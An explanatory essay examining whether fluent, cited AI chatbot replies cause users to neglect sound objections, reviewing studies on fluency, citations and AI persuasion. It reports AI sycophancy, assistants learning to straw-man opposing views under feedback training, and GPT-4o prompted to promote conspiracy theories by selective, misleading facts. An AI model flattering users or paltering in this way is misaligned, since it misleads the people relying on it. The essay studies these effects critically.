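# Whether fluent, well-sourced AI replies suppress challenges to users' views

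## What it means for an AI reply to suppress a challenge

AI chatbots, programs built on large language models, answer questions in fluent prose and often attach references. Many people now use them to check claims and to argue. Several writers worry that a quick, well-referenced answer can lead a person to stop thinking about an objection too soon.

Suppose a primary school teacher believes that homework raises her pupils' attainment, and a colleague objects that the research behind this belief mostly followed teenagers. The teacher pastes the objection into a chatbot and within seconds has four tidy paragraphs citing six real studies that found a benefit from homework. She reads the reply and decides that the matter is settled. Nothing in the reply is false, but five of the six studies followed teenagers, and the teacher never learns that her colleague had a point.

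A challenge is a reason offered against someone's view. The colleague's challenge is sound because, given the evidence available, it ought to change the teacher's confidence. It doesn't show that she is wrong, since homework may help seven-year-olds too. The teacher skipped critical engagement, which means restating the objection, checking the evidence for it, and looking for the best answer to it.

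It is hard to say how often people use chatbots this way. The nearest public record is from the social network X, where anyone can tag the AI assistant Grok in a thread and get a public answer. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) used a language model to sort 169,137 such requests from spring 2025 by purpose. Most (79.8%) were replies in existing threads. In 17.8% the user wanted a claim verified, and 12.5% were debate, meaning that the user challenged a view or wanted arguments for one. The debate category is broad and includes requests to choose between Messi and Ronaldo. Still, people clearly do bring an AI into arguments they are already having.

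### Who is challenging whom

The teacher's case is one of three arrangements that are easy to run together:

- The AI defends the user's view against someone else's challenge, as happened to the teacher.
- The AI answers the user's own doubt about an accepted claim. A patient reads that a standard drug works less well than doctors think, half believes it, and asks a chatbot, which explains with references why the drug is standard.
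- The AI itself challenges the user's view.

An AI reply can suppress a challenge when it defends the user or answers the user's doubt, because in both cases there is already a challenge for it to remove. When the AI itself challenges the user, there is no outside objection to suppress. Experiments on that case are still a useful comparison, since they test what makes an AI's words convincing. In *Just the Facts* (2026), for example, an AI that only supplied facts and counterarguments reduced conspiracy beliefs about as much as one instructed to persuade, while an AI barred from using evidence or reasoned argument did much worse. That is encouraging, but it may not carry over to the teacher, because people whose beliefs are under attack have a motive to look for flaws in the reply, whereas she got the answer she was hoping for.

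### The definition and its neighbours

An AI reply suppresses a sound challenge when it causes someone to give that challenge less critical thought than they otherwise would, and the evidence in the reply does not justify this. If the teacher would have ignored her colleague anyway, the reply did not suppress the challenge. If the reply had cited five good studies of seven-year-olds, it would have answered the challenge, and she could reasonably have stopped considering it.

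This differs from censorship because nobody has to intend it and the challenge still reaches people. The teacher has the challenge in front of her and can go back to it whenever she likes.

Persuasion is more closely related to suppression. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence directed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. The teacher believed in homework both before and after the reply, so an experiment that asked for her opinion at both points would record no effect, or a slight rise in confidence. The usual way of measuring persuasion can therefore miss suppression.

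The case also doesn't fit the distinction that researchers usually draw between manipulation and rational persuasion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing people without their full awareness or understanding, and rational persuasion as using honest argument so that people authentically endorse their new beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues add that rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny. The teacher's chatbot did nothing to bypass her reasoning, so "manipulation" seems wrong, but "rational persuasion" doesn't fit either because she didn't scrutinize the evidence.

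Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter the user more than the facts support. It describes the AI's behaviour, whereas suppression is an effect on the reader. A sycophantic reply may well cause suppression, or the user may see through it. Suppression can also happen without sycophancy. The patient with doubts about a drug could drop a sound challenge after a reply that politely disagreed with him throughout.

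Two recent papers coin terms for something similar. Wang (2026), in *Early Epistemic Settlement in AI-Assisted Writing*, argues that when a language model supplies a passage that works at that point in an argument, accepting it can end the writer's own attempts before she has made connections that would have changed what she could argue. Wang adds that this can happen even when she understands the passage fully and judges it correctly. Suppression is narrower, because it requires that the evidence did not warrant stopping. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses "deliberative closure" for the loss of a person's own inquiry and reflection, as when a museum chatbot gives visitors a definitive reading of an artwork. Those visitors lose some reflection even though no one has challenged anything.

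Deference is a harder case for the definition. A user might drop a sound challenge simply because the AI is usually right. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) describes AI preemptionism, the view that a reliable AI's output should replace the user's own reasons. The argument for it is that if a system reliably outperforms you, mixing in your own judgement lowers your accuracy. A preemptionist would say that the teacher did nothing wrong, provided that the chatbot is that reliable about homework.

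Lange rejects preemptionism and treats AI output as one reason to weigh with the user's others. On this view, the user should defer by default to a system with a well-established advantage, except in four situations: the question lies outside the system's validated domain, the system shows bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not take into account. The colleague's objection could easily be a reason of that last kind, but after pasting it into the chatbot, the teacher may assume that the system has taken it into account.

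To account for deference, the definition should count the AI's known reliability on that kind of question as part of the evidence its reply carries. Users are then justified in deferring to an AI because of its good record, but not because it writes well. In practice, users of a general chatbot rarely know its record on the kind of question they are asking.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that deference does harm only when it leads people to distorted beliefs, inauthentic value judgements or actions at odds with their values. Across 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, they found severe potential to distort a user's picture of reality in fewer than one in a thousand. Suppression could be more common than that, because they were looking for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, and a reply like the teacher's, accurate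 but beside the point, would probably not stand out.

### Better discrimination, fewer sound challenges examined

An AI can make people better at telling good challenges from bad ones while they examine fewer of the good ones. Take some invented figures for how often users examine the challenges that they meet:

| | Sound challenges examined | Unsound challenges examined | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
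| Without AI | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| With AI | 35% | 15% | 20 points |

The gap has doubled, so users now discriminate better between sound and unsound challenges, but they also drop 65% of the sound ones, up from 40%. If users face 100 challenges of each type, they examine 110 without AI, of which 60 are sound, and 50 with AI, of which 35 are sound. Sound challenges therefore make up a larger share of what they examine (70%, up from 55%), but users examine 25 fewer of them.

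Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing yes-or-no judgements, separates the two changes. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) uses it to split belief in false claims into three causes: low truth sensitivity (a poor ability to tell true from false), a low acceptance threshold (a readiness to call anything true), and myside bias (a lower threshold for claims that suit one's own views). The theory also applies to the decision to examine a challenge. If *H* is the share of sound challenges that users examine, *F* is the share of unsound ones they examine, and *z* converts a proportion to a position on the standard normal curve, then sensitivity is *z(H) − z(F)* and the threshold for examining is *−½[z(H) + z(F)]*.

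In the example, sensitivity rises from 0.25 to 0.65 and the threshold rises from −0.13 to 0.71. If users had gained the sensitivity but still examined 60% of sound challenges, they would have examined only about 35% of unsound ones, down from 50%. So users examine fewer sound challenges because the threshold rose, and their better sensitivity did not require them to become that much choosier. If myside bias raised the threshold mainly for challenges to views the user already holds, the loss would be worse for those challenges.

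Something like this threshold shift occurs with other aids to judgement. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) showed fact-checks, media literacy tips or news coverage of misinformation to people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Belief in false claims fell. Belief in true claims also fell, though that drop was not statistically significant in Hong Kong. The effects had disappeared in the American follow-up a week later. The study measured how accurate people thought claims were, not whether they stopped examining them, but the results show that help with spotting bad information can also reduce belief in accurate information.

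Whether the trade in the example is bad depends on the stakes. If sound and unsound challenges are equally common, then for every 100 of each, the AI spares users 35 pointless examinations but loses them 25 useful ones. Users are worse off if the benefit of a useful examination is more than 1.4 times the burden of a pointless one. If only one challenge in ten is sound, the break-even figure rises to 12.6. The trade is probably good for someone sorting crank mail, but it is bad for a safety engineer. The 25 lost examinations may not all be due to suppression, since some replies may have contained evidence that fairly met the challenge.

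### The worry in five premises

Spelled out, the worry needs all of the following:

1. People credit fluent, sourced replies beyond the evidence in them.
2. The replies they get mostly favour the view they already hold or the majority view.
3. After such a reply they examine the challenge less.
4. This happens to sound challenges too.
5. The losses add up in public discussion and in science.

A person can accept some of these claims and reject the rest. For example, someone who believes that people examine challenges less after an AI reply, but that only unsound challenges are neglected as a result, should conclude that the AI saves people time.

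Premise 2 combines two pulls that can conflict. A system that companies tune to please its users will lean towards what each user already thinks. The writer Dan Williams instead expects language models to shift influence back towards expert opinion, and calls them a "technocratising force". *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes this passage with approval, and Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* traces the term to a March 2026 essay by Williams. Both pulls work against a challenge to the accepted view when the user already holds that view. When the user holds a minority view, the pulls conflict, and the stronger one determines which challenges are suppressed.

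The choice of chatbot also matters. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, compared the verdicts of two chatbots, Grok and Perplexity, on the same posts. The two agreed 52.6% of the time and flatly contradicted each other 13.6% of the time. Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to ask Grok for fact-checks, and the reverse held for Perplexity.

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) offers a model of premise 5, the step from individuals to a whole society. People's beliefs shape what language models produce, and that output shapes people's beliefs in turn. If people trust the output too much, the loop can entrench confident false beliefs across a population. In real chat logs, the study found that the diversity of concepts fell around the release of new model versions, which it counts as partial support. But a fall in diversity doesn't by itself show that sound challenges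 are being lost. Individual losses also might not add up, because people can repeat a challenge, as the teacher's colleague could by raising the point again next week.

### Earlier statements of the worry, and the opposite hope

Beth Barnes gave an early version in *Risks from AI persuasion*, written around the end of 2021, in which the mechanism is training on user feedback. Asking people whether an explanation convinced them is cheaper than having experts check whether it was correct, so companies will do more of it. In the scenario Barnes labels "central" for five years ahead, which is about now, assistants get their best ratings on contentious topics when they give compelling arguments for the user's position and straw men of the other side, so they learn to do this more. Premise 2 would then hold without anyone wanting it to. Barnes was far from sure of this, and also described an optimistic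 scenario in which assistants avoid hot-button topics. Barnes noted that past alarms about epistemic decline have mostly turned out wrong, so a new one should meet a higher burden of evidence.

*A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In* (Gooen, 2025), a self-described work of speculative fiction, takes the idea further. In its scenario, each political camp has its own reasoning system by 2028, and the most accurate one is slow, expensive and widely disliked. The systems come to agree on precise, near-term facts, where errors show up quickly, but they diverge on everything that is hard to test, where they get steadily better at keeping their users convinced. The story is not evidence, but this split is plausible, and suppression should do the most lasting damage where no later event will show users what they missed.

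Heterodox Academy, a group that promotes open inquiry and disagreement in universities, published a more empirical piece. In *Could Artificial Intelligence undermine constructive disagreement?*, Rozado (2025) simulated 2,400 conversations in which an artificial user disagreed with a chatbot's answer on everyday topics such as travel or relationships. Another model then judged whether the chatbot's next message showed hints of flattery. Depending on the chatbot, about 10% to over 50% did. When the artificial user promoted conspiratorial or implausible claims, between 3% and 20% of replies offered some validation. Rozado infers that people who get used to this may lose their tolerance for disagreement. The simulation can't show that, because it had no human participants and the artificial user was arguing with the AI itself, not facing a challenge from a third person. It is relevant to what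 sort of replies people get, which is part of premise 2.

The opposite hope is that AI will help people find out what is true. Finnveden describes it in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), an essay for the research group Forethought. The central idea is "asymmetric persuasion", which means how good an AI is at convincing people of true things compared with how good it is at convincing them of anything. Finnveden cites a test in which models of the time seemed significantly better at persuading people of truths. Finnveden also argues that good habits may reinforce themselves, since people often choose the truth when the choice is clear enough. Bad habits may do the same, because people who start out badly informed can't tell which methods to trust. The survey experiment by Renault and colleagues gives the hope some support, since seeing an AI's fact-check shifted the accuracy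 of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies.

Finnveden suggests that independent evaluators test whether people answer questions on a topic better or worse after talking to an AI about related matters. This is a good way to detect a misleading AI, but the users in the worked example might well pass, because they have become much better at telling sound challenges from unsound ones. Evaluators would not notice the 25 sound challenges in every hundred that these users stopped examining unless they counted those separately.

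## Whether polish or evidence makes an AI reply convincing

The worry assumes that people trust fluent, sourced replies more than the evidence in them justifies. Good prose might cause this by making claims feel truer than they are. Or the prose might hardly matter, and readers might be responding to the number of facts without knowing whether they are correct or relevant. Making chatbots write more plainly would help in the first case but change little in the second.

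### Why easy reading feels true

Processing fluency is psychologists' term for how easily people take in information, and people tend to treat this ease as a sign of truth. This is a decent rule of thumb, because most claims people come across are true and familiar claims are easier to take in. But ease can also come from things unrelated to truth.

The best-studied of these is repetition. In 1977 Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino had people rate trivia statements on three occasions, two weeks apart. Some statements came up every time, and people increasingly rated those as true. This is now called the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies of it with 31,184 participants. A 2010 meta-analysis put the effect at roughly 0.4 to 0.5 standard deviations, which psychologists would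 call medium-sized.

An AI reply is usually new to its reader, though, so legibility is a closer comparison than repetition. In 1999 Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read. People were more inclined to believe the legible ones, but only by 0.13 standard deviations. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen legible statement would seem truer than a hard-to-read one about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A repeated statement would seem truer than a new one about 64% of the time.

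Even the small effect of legibility may not be real. *Revisiting the Effect of Discrepant Perceptual Fluency on Truth Judgments* describes two online attempts to reproduce a 2008 finding about colour contrast. People read the high-contrast statements faster, so the contrast made reading easier, but they did not rate those statements as truer.

Good writing may still have a larger effect than the colour experiments indicate. *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* reports that ease of understanding matters more for judgements of truth, while ease of seeing matters more for judgements of beauty. A chatbot's tidy paragraphs mainly make its replies easier to understand. But these experiments mostly used isolated trivia that people knew little about, and someone weighing an objection to their own view usually has more information to judge by.

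### Longer explanations and misplaced confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 179 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o to multiple-choice or trivia questions, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The researchers varied the explanation that came with the answer. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. A third kind gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure".

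People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanation was long. But they got no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a person rated a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, where 50% is guessing.

The longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them judge the answers. Polish may not have been the cause, because longer explanations also give more reasons, which most participants lacked the expertise to assess. When people overruled the AI on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, while the AI's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. The study also used models that are now old, and no participant was defending a view of their own.

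People can also be confident in wrong judgments without reading AI prose. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), people judged factual claims with the help of an AI explanation, search passages, or both. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average confidence was above 0.6 even when they were wrong. Those who saw only the search passages were more confident than those who saw only the AI explanation, whether they were right or wrong.

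Some evidence also suggests that harder prose can go with more persuasion. In *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences*, Xue, Oh and colleagues (2025) asked 937 American adults to question ChatGPT about subjects such as vaccines, immigration and microplastics. When ChatGPT's language was more complex, people rated the replies lower and found it less likeable and less intelligent. Yet they also ended up more supportive of vaccination and more worried about climate change, after adjusting for their earlier attitudes. If easy reading drove persuasion, complex replies should have persuaded people less. However, the researchers did not assign complexity at random, so something else about those chats could explain the pattern.

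### Removing one ingredient at a time

In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that talking to an AI could weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. The effects were 0.79 and 1.15 standard deviations, far larger than corrections usually achieve, and lasted at least two months. *Just the Facts* reports two further experiments in which the same researchers tried to find out why.

Participants named a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. An AI then argued against the theory, and they rated their confidence again. The first experiment (1,290 people, GPT-4) compared a standard conversation with versions that each changed one thing. The second (903 people, GPT-5.2) compared the standard conversation with a single message and with a chat about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs.

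| Experiment | Version | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| 1 | AI informs instead of persuading | 11.6 |
| 1 | Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| 1 | Persuasive aim announced beforehand | 9.1 |
| 1 | Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| 1 | No facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |
| 2 | Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| 2 | Single message | 11.8 |
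| 2 | Unrelated chat | 1.4 |

Belief fell at least as much when the AI wrote an average of 588 words per conversation instead of 1,226. The model kept two thirds of its factual claims but dropped most of the friendly material, so rapport probably had little effect on belief.

Telling people that the AI aimed to persuade them did not clearly reduce the fall in belief. It should have done so if they had been less wary because the AI seemed neutral. Presenting the conversation as a debate, which might have made people defensive, made no clear difference either.

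The single-message version removed all back-and-forth and kept an estimated 79% of the standard effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%. It is the version most like the teacher's case, where one reply to one objection was enough.

Only removing the facts and arguments made a large difference. In that version, the AI averaged 0.7 specific factual claims per conversation, compared with about 13 in the others. It still wrote fluently, used more stories and analogies than the standard version, and asked participants to think about the people affected by the events in 91% of its opening messages. But it reduced belief only about a third as much as the standard version. Some of that reduction may be ordinary drift, since belief also fell slightly among people who had only chatted about something unrelated.

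These results count against the idea that polish persuades by itself. They don't show whether polish makes evidence more persuasive, because every version was well written. Testing that would require giving some participants the same facts in clumsy prose. The no-facts version also lost most of its references to sources and experts, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the facts from the effect of their apparent backing.

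The comparisons were also imprecise. In the first experiment, each could reliably detect only differences of about 6 or 7 points or more, which is over half of the standard effect, so a feature that contributed a quarter of the effect could easily have been missed. When participants' belief fell, they mostly credited the AI's facts and logic, but this is weak evidence against an effect of fluency because people may not notice when ease of reading sways them.

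### The same arguments, delivered differently

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, kept the arguments much the same and varied the delivery. GPT-4 tried to change Americans' views on immigration (1,862 people) or on the place of teachers' political views in the classroom (1,819 people). Depending on the group, participants got:

- a generic message
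- a message tailored to their traits and beliefs
- a six-turn conversation in which the AI argued its case
- a six-turn "motivational interview", in which the AI drew out their own reasons for changing their mind

To check that the substance matched, the researchers had a model summarize each person's messages in one sentence. The summaries overlapped heavily between versions.

Most versions moved opinion by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points. Neither tailoring nor conversation clearly beat the generic message. The motivational interview was often the weakest and had no significant effect on opinions on immigration. It was the version in which the AI supplied no new information or arguments, so its weaker effect fits the result for conspiracy beliefs.

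As in the conspiracy experiments, all four versions used a chatbot's usual clear prose, so the study is better evidence about personalization and interaction than about polish. The smallest difference between versions it could reliably detect was about 1.5 points, around half of a typical effect in this study.

### Many claims, whether or not they are true

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied persuasion with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. They told the models to use one of eight strategies, such as storytelling, appealing to moral values, or giving facts and evidence. Giving facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated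 with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The models that persuaded best were less accurate when their strategy was to rely on facts. With this strategy, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other strategies, it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. The errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell a little further but it did not become more persuasive.

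These experiments also found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. In the conspiracy study, a single message had 79% of a conversation's effect, which makes the conversation about 27% more persuasive. The plausible range for that advantage runs from zero to about 72%, which includes the 41% to 52% found in these experiments. A conversation also has room for more claims than a short message, so its advantage may come partly from the extra information.

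In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than professional canvassers and elite debaters, including four world champions. Debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and came almost at once. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its advantage over debaters who had trained against it disappeared.

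This restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so it can't show by itself which of them mattered. But across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of words, which suggests that content mattered more than length.

Halving the AI's replies did not make them measurably less persuasive in the conspiracy experiment, but the cut there was milder, from about 26 claims to 18. If claims mattered as much there as the restricted AI's results suggest, losing that many would have reduced persuasion by about 1.5 points, which the experiment was far too imprecise to detect.

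People were persuaded about as much when claims were inaccurate as when they were accurate, and felt just as strongly that they had learned a lot. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought the persuader had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations for why replies with more claims are more persuasive. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that a particular person finds convincing. People may also treat the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. If so, some of what looks like a response to evidence is a response to appearance, which makes the effects of polish and evidence harder to separate.

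### When being moved by evidence goes wrong

One could see most of this as good news, because if AI replies persuade people mainly through facts and arguments, those who change their minds are being reasonable. *Just the Facts* supports a version of this view, since it found that many believers in conspiracy theories were more responsive to evidence than psychologists have often assumed.

But an AI can use the same method to mislead. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, asked 2,724 Americans to pick a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version without its safeguards, belief rose by 13.7 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. With the ordinary version, belief rose by 11.9 points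 or fell by 12.9. The difference between the size of the rise and the size of the fall was not statistically significant in either experiment. People rated the arguments for the conspiracy as stronger, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing them.

Arguing for the truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 8% of those who heard the case for it. In a third experiment, the researchers told the AI to use only accurate arguments. Belief then rose by just 4.8 points when the AI argued for the theory, but still fell by 11.2 points when the AI argued against it. The AI failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. It often started out arguing for the theory and ended up arguing against it as it laid out accurate facts.

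The remaining 4.8 points are the most relevant to the teacher. On a 100-point accuracy scale, the AI's claims averaged 90 when it argued for the conspiracy and 91 when it argued against it. It misled people mostly by picking suggestive facts and leaving out context, which psychologists call paltering. Checking each claim would not expose this, just as checking the teacher's six studies would only confirm that all six are real.

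The researchers told the AI to promote the conspiracy, whereas nobody told the teacher's chatbot to defend homework. The experiment shows that true but selective facts can mislead, but it doesn't show how often ordinary chatbots select facts this way.

Someone who reads a dozen accurate points in favour of a claim, and has no reason to suspect that the AI left out the other side, may be right to become more confident. But the reply can still suppress a sound challenge to that claim.

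The premise needs rewording. People seem to trust AI replies more than the evidence in them warrants, but the main reason so far appears to be that they can't tell which of the many claims are accurate or what is missing. The evidence that polished writing causes this trust is much weaker, though no experiment covered here compared the same evidence in good and bad prose.

### Changing a belief and examining a challenge

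These experiments measured what people believed or how confident they were, not whether they examined challenges to their views. A participant whose belief in a conspiracy fell by ten points may have worked through the AI's arguments or skimmed them and been impressed.

*Just the Facts* reanalysed data from the 2024 work and found that people who scored one standard deviation higher on open-minded thinking moved about 3.7 points further. This would fit with people being persuaded by thinking the evidence through. But they filled in the questionnaire about 12 days after the conversation, and it measures a general attitude to evidence, so it can't show how carefully anyone read the AI's replies.

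The study with debaters offers a less direct test. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less chance to think of counterarguments. If so, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders', because opinions formed with little thought tend to fade faster. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the humans' from 7.3 to 0.4. A larger share of the AI's effect remained, which counts against Hackenburg and colleagues' explanation. But the remaining human effect was too small to measure well, so this is not strong evidence.

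The most encouraging result comes from the debriefing in the study that promoted conspiracies. The researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 17.7 points, to below its level before the study, so people could still change their minds after a persuasive reply. But the researchers gave everyone the rebuttal and checked that they understood why they were getting it. The teacher would have to reconsider her colleague's objection on her own, after a reply that made it seem she had already dealt with it. Research on cognitive surrender, Shaw and Nave's term for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, comes closer to testing whether people do this unprompted.

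## What citations and apparent neutrality add to a reply

The teacher had two reasons to trust her chatbot besides how well it wrote. Its reply cited six studies, and it had no obvious stake in the argument about homework, whereas her colleague was trying to change her mind. Citations and impartiality are sensible things to look for in a source. She could see at a glance that the reply had references and seemed impartial, but she would have needed an evening to find out whether either was a good reason to trust it.

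### Four things a reference can be

Readers can check four things about a reference, each harder than the last: whether it is present, whether it is real, whether it supports the sentence it follows, and whether it is representative of the research on the question.

| Property | What it means | How a reader can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Present | The reply attaches a source | Look at the reply |
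| Real | The source exists and the link leads to it | Open the link |
| Supportive | The source backs the sentence it follows | Read the relevant part of the source |
| Representative | The cited sources reflect the research as a whole | Find out what the reply left out |

Suppose twenty equally good trials have tested whether a herbal supplement helps people sleep. Four found a benefit and sixteen found none. A man who takes the supplement pastes in a friend's objection that it doesn't work, and the chatbot replies that several trials found a benefit, citing the four. All four trials exist and support the chatbot's claim. The man could read every one without finding a mistake and still be wrong to dismiss his friend's objection.

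### Whether people notice bad references

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers cut the answers to three sentences and, depending on the group, added no citations, one, or five. Some participants got valid citations, the top Google results for the answer's text, while others got random ones from earlier participants' questions.

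Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five could easily be due to chance. After adjusting for age, education and similar factors, valid citations added about 0.39 points compared with none, while random ones added about 0.13. An increase of 0.13 is too small to support Ding and colleagues' conclusion that even random citations raise trust. Their analysis also treated about 3,040 ratings as independent, although they came from only 303 people, which makes all these results look more certain than they are.

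In a larger experiment, adding reference links to AI answers made people trust them more, and broken, invalid or made-up links raised trust as much as valid ones. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 Americans answers from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above some search results. The nine questions included whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. The links also made people more willing to share the answers. Participants trusted an answer more when an invented approval rating showed that most users had found it helpful than when it showed that few had.

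The two experiments may have produced different results on bad references because those in the first were easier to spot. A random citation in the first experiment could come from an unrelated question, and its web address might reveal that, whereas a made-up reference can look plausible.

People who trusted an answer with broken links were wrong to give the links credit without knowing whether they led to anything, but they weren't necessarily wrong about the answer, since its text was the same either way. This supports the sourcing half of the first premise, although the links clearly raised trust for only three of the nine questions: inflation policy, civilian oversight of the police, and jobs replaced by AI. They had no clear effect for gun control, immigration, taxes, healthcare, vaccines or climate change. Many Americans already have firm views on those subjects, so links may do less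 for someone who is defending a position. But results for single questions are noisy, and the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

It can be reasonable to trust an answer more because it has references, even if you don't open them. Citing a source makes a false claim easier to catch, so people who are bluffing tend to avoid it. This reasoning is weaker for AI replies. Pew Research Center found that 88% of the AI summaries in its March 2025 study of Google searches cited three or more sources. If a system attaches references to nearly everything, their presence is almost no help in telling which answers are right, though they are still useful to anyone who opens them.

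### How often people open the sources

Ding and colleagues found that 83 of the 197 people who saw citations (42%) checked at least one, but they did so for only about 10% of the answers. Checking meant holding the mouse over a citation to see its web address, so even these figures overstate how many people consulted a source. Of those who saw five citations per answer, 58% checked at least once, compared with 25% of those who saw one.

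Surveys give a similar figure for news. According to the trade publication Press Gazette, the 2026 Digital News Report found that 42% of people who use chatbots for news say they always or often click through to the original sources. The figure is 56% in South Korea and 26% in Denmark. A much lower figure in the same report, 4%, is the share of all respondents, most of whom don't get news from chatbots, as one of the report's co-authors explains in the Reuters Institute's *Our podcast* (2026). She also warns that people may misremember how often they click, or give the answer that makes them look good.

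In records of actual browsing, quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, Pew found that people clicked a link in Google's AI summary on just 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of those pages, compared with 16% of pages with only ordinary results. These figures can't be compared directly with the 42%, which counts people who say they click often, whereas Pew counted single visits. Many searches are also for simple facts that nobody needs to verify. Still, most AI references probably go unopened.

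In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people gave lower trust ratings to answers whose citations they had checked. It is tempting to conclude that checking makes people more sceptical, but there are at least three explanations:

- People checked because they already doubted the answer.
- They checked, disliked what they saw, and lowered their rating.
- Something else, such as a cautious temperament or a difficult question, led both to checking and to low trust.

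Answers with random citations that people had checked scored 7.55 on average, no higher than the 7.73 for answers with no citations. People may have spotted the irrelevant source and withdrawn the extra trust, or they may have doubted those answers from the start. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because participants chose for themselves whether to check and gave only one rating per answer. There were also few answers with checked random citations to analyse. People who checked a random citation did not trust the chatbot's later answers any less, which counts against the idea that they were finding out anything important.

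Li and Aral, by contrast, found that people who trusted the AI's results more also clicked more, though they spent less time on them. A survey that Ipsos ran for British publishers may help explain the disagreement. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that about a third of users see no need to click through when they completely distrust a source, and about a third see no need when they completely trust it. If people with moderate trust click most, more trust could go with either more checking or less, depending on how much people trust the source at first. However, publishers have a commercial interest in this subject, and the survey asked people what they would do rather than recording what they did. To settle the matter, researchers would have to choose at random who gets a prompt to open the sources and compare trust between the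 groups.

The harm from unopened sources depends on how often those sources fail to support the text. Li and Aral cite audits from 2023 and 2024 that found AI search engines prone to error, but the systems have changed too much since then for those error rates to still apply. Even a current audit would probably miss the supplement user's problem. An auditor who compares each sentence with its source would pass that reply, because checking its sentences wouldn't reveal the sixteen trials it left out.

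In the opinion piece *AI 'Trustwashing' Changes How Consumers Judge Credibility*, Bailey (2025) recommends that AI answers show their sources by default and clearly connect claims to evidence. Li and Aral's results suggest that this would both help and harm. People who saw links clicked more and spent longer on the results than people who saw none, but the links also raised average trust, whether or not they worked.

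### Whether an AI seems more neutral than a person

Readers can rarely check what a reply has left out, so they have to trust that the writer had no reason to omit anything. An AI's apparent neutrality matters because people who believe a chatbot has no side may assume that its list of studies is fair.

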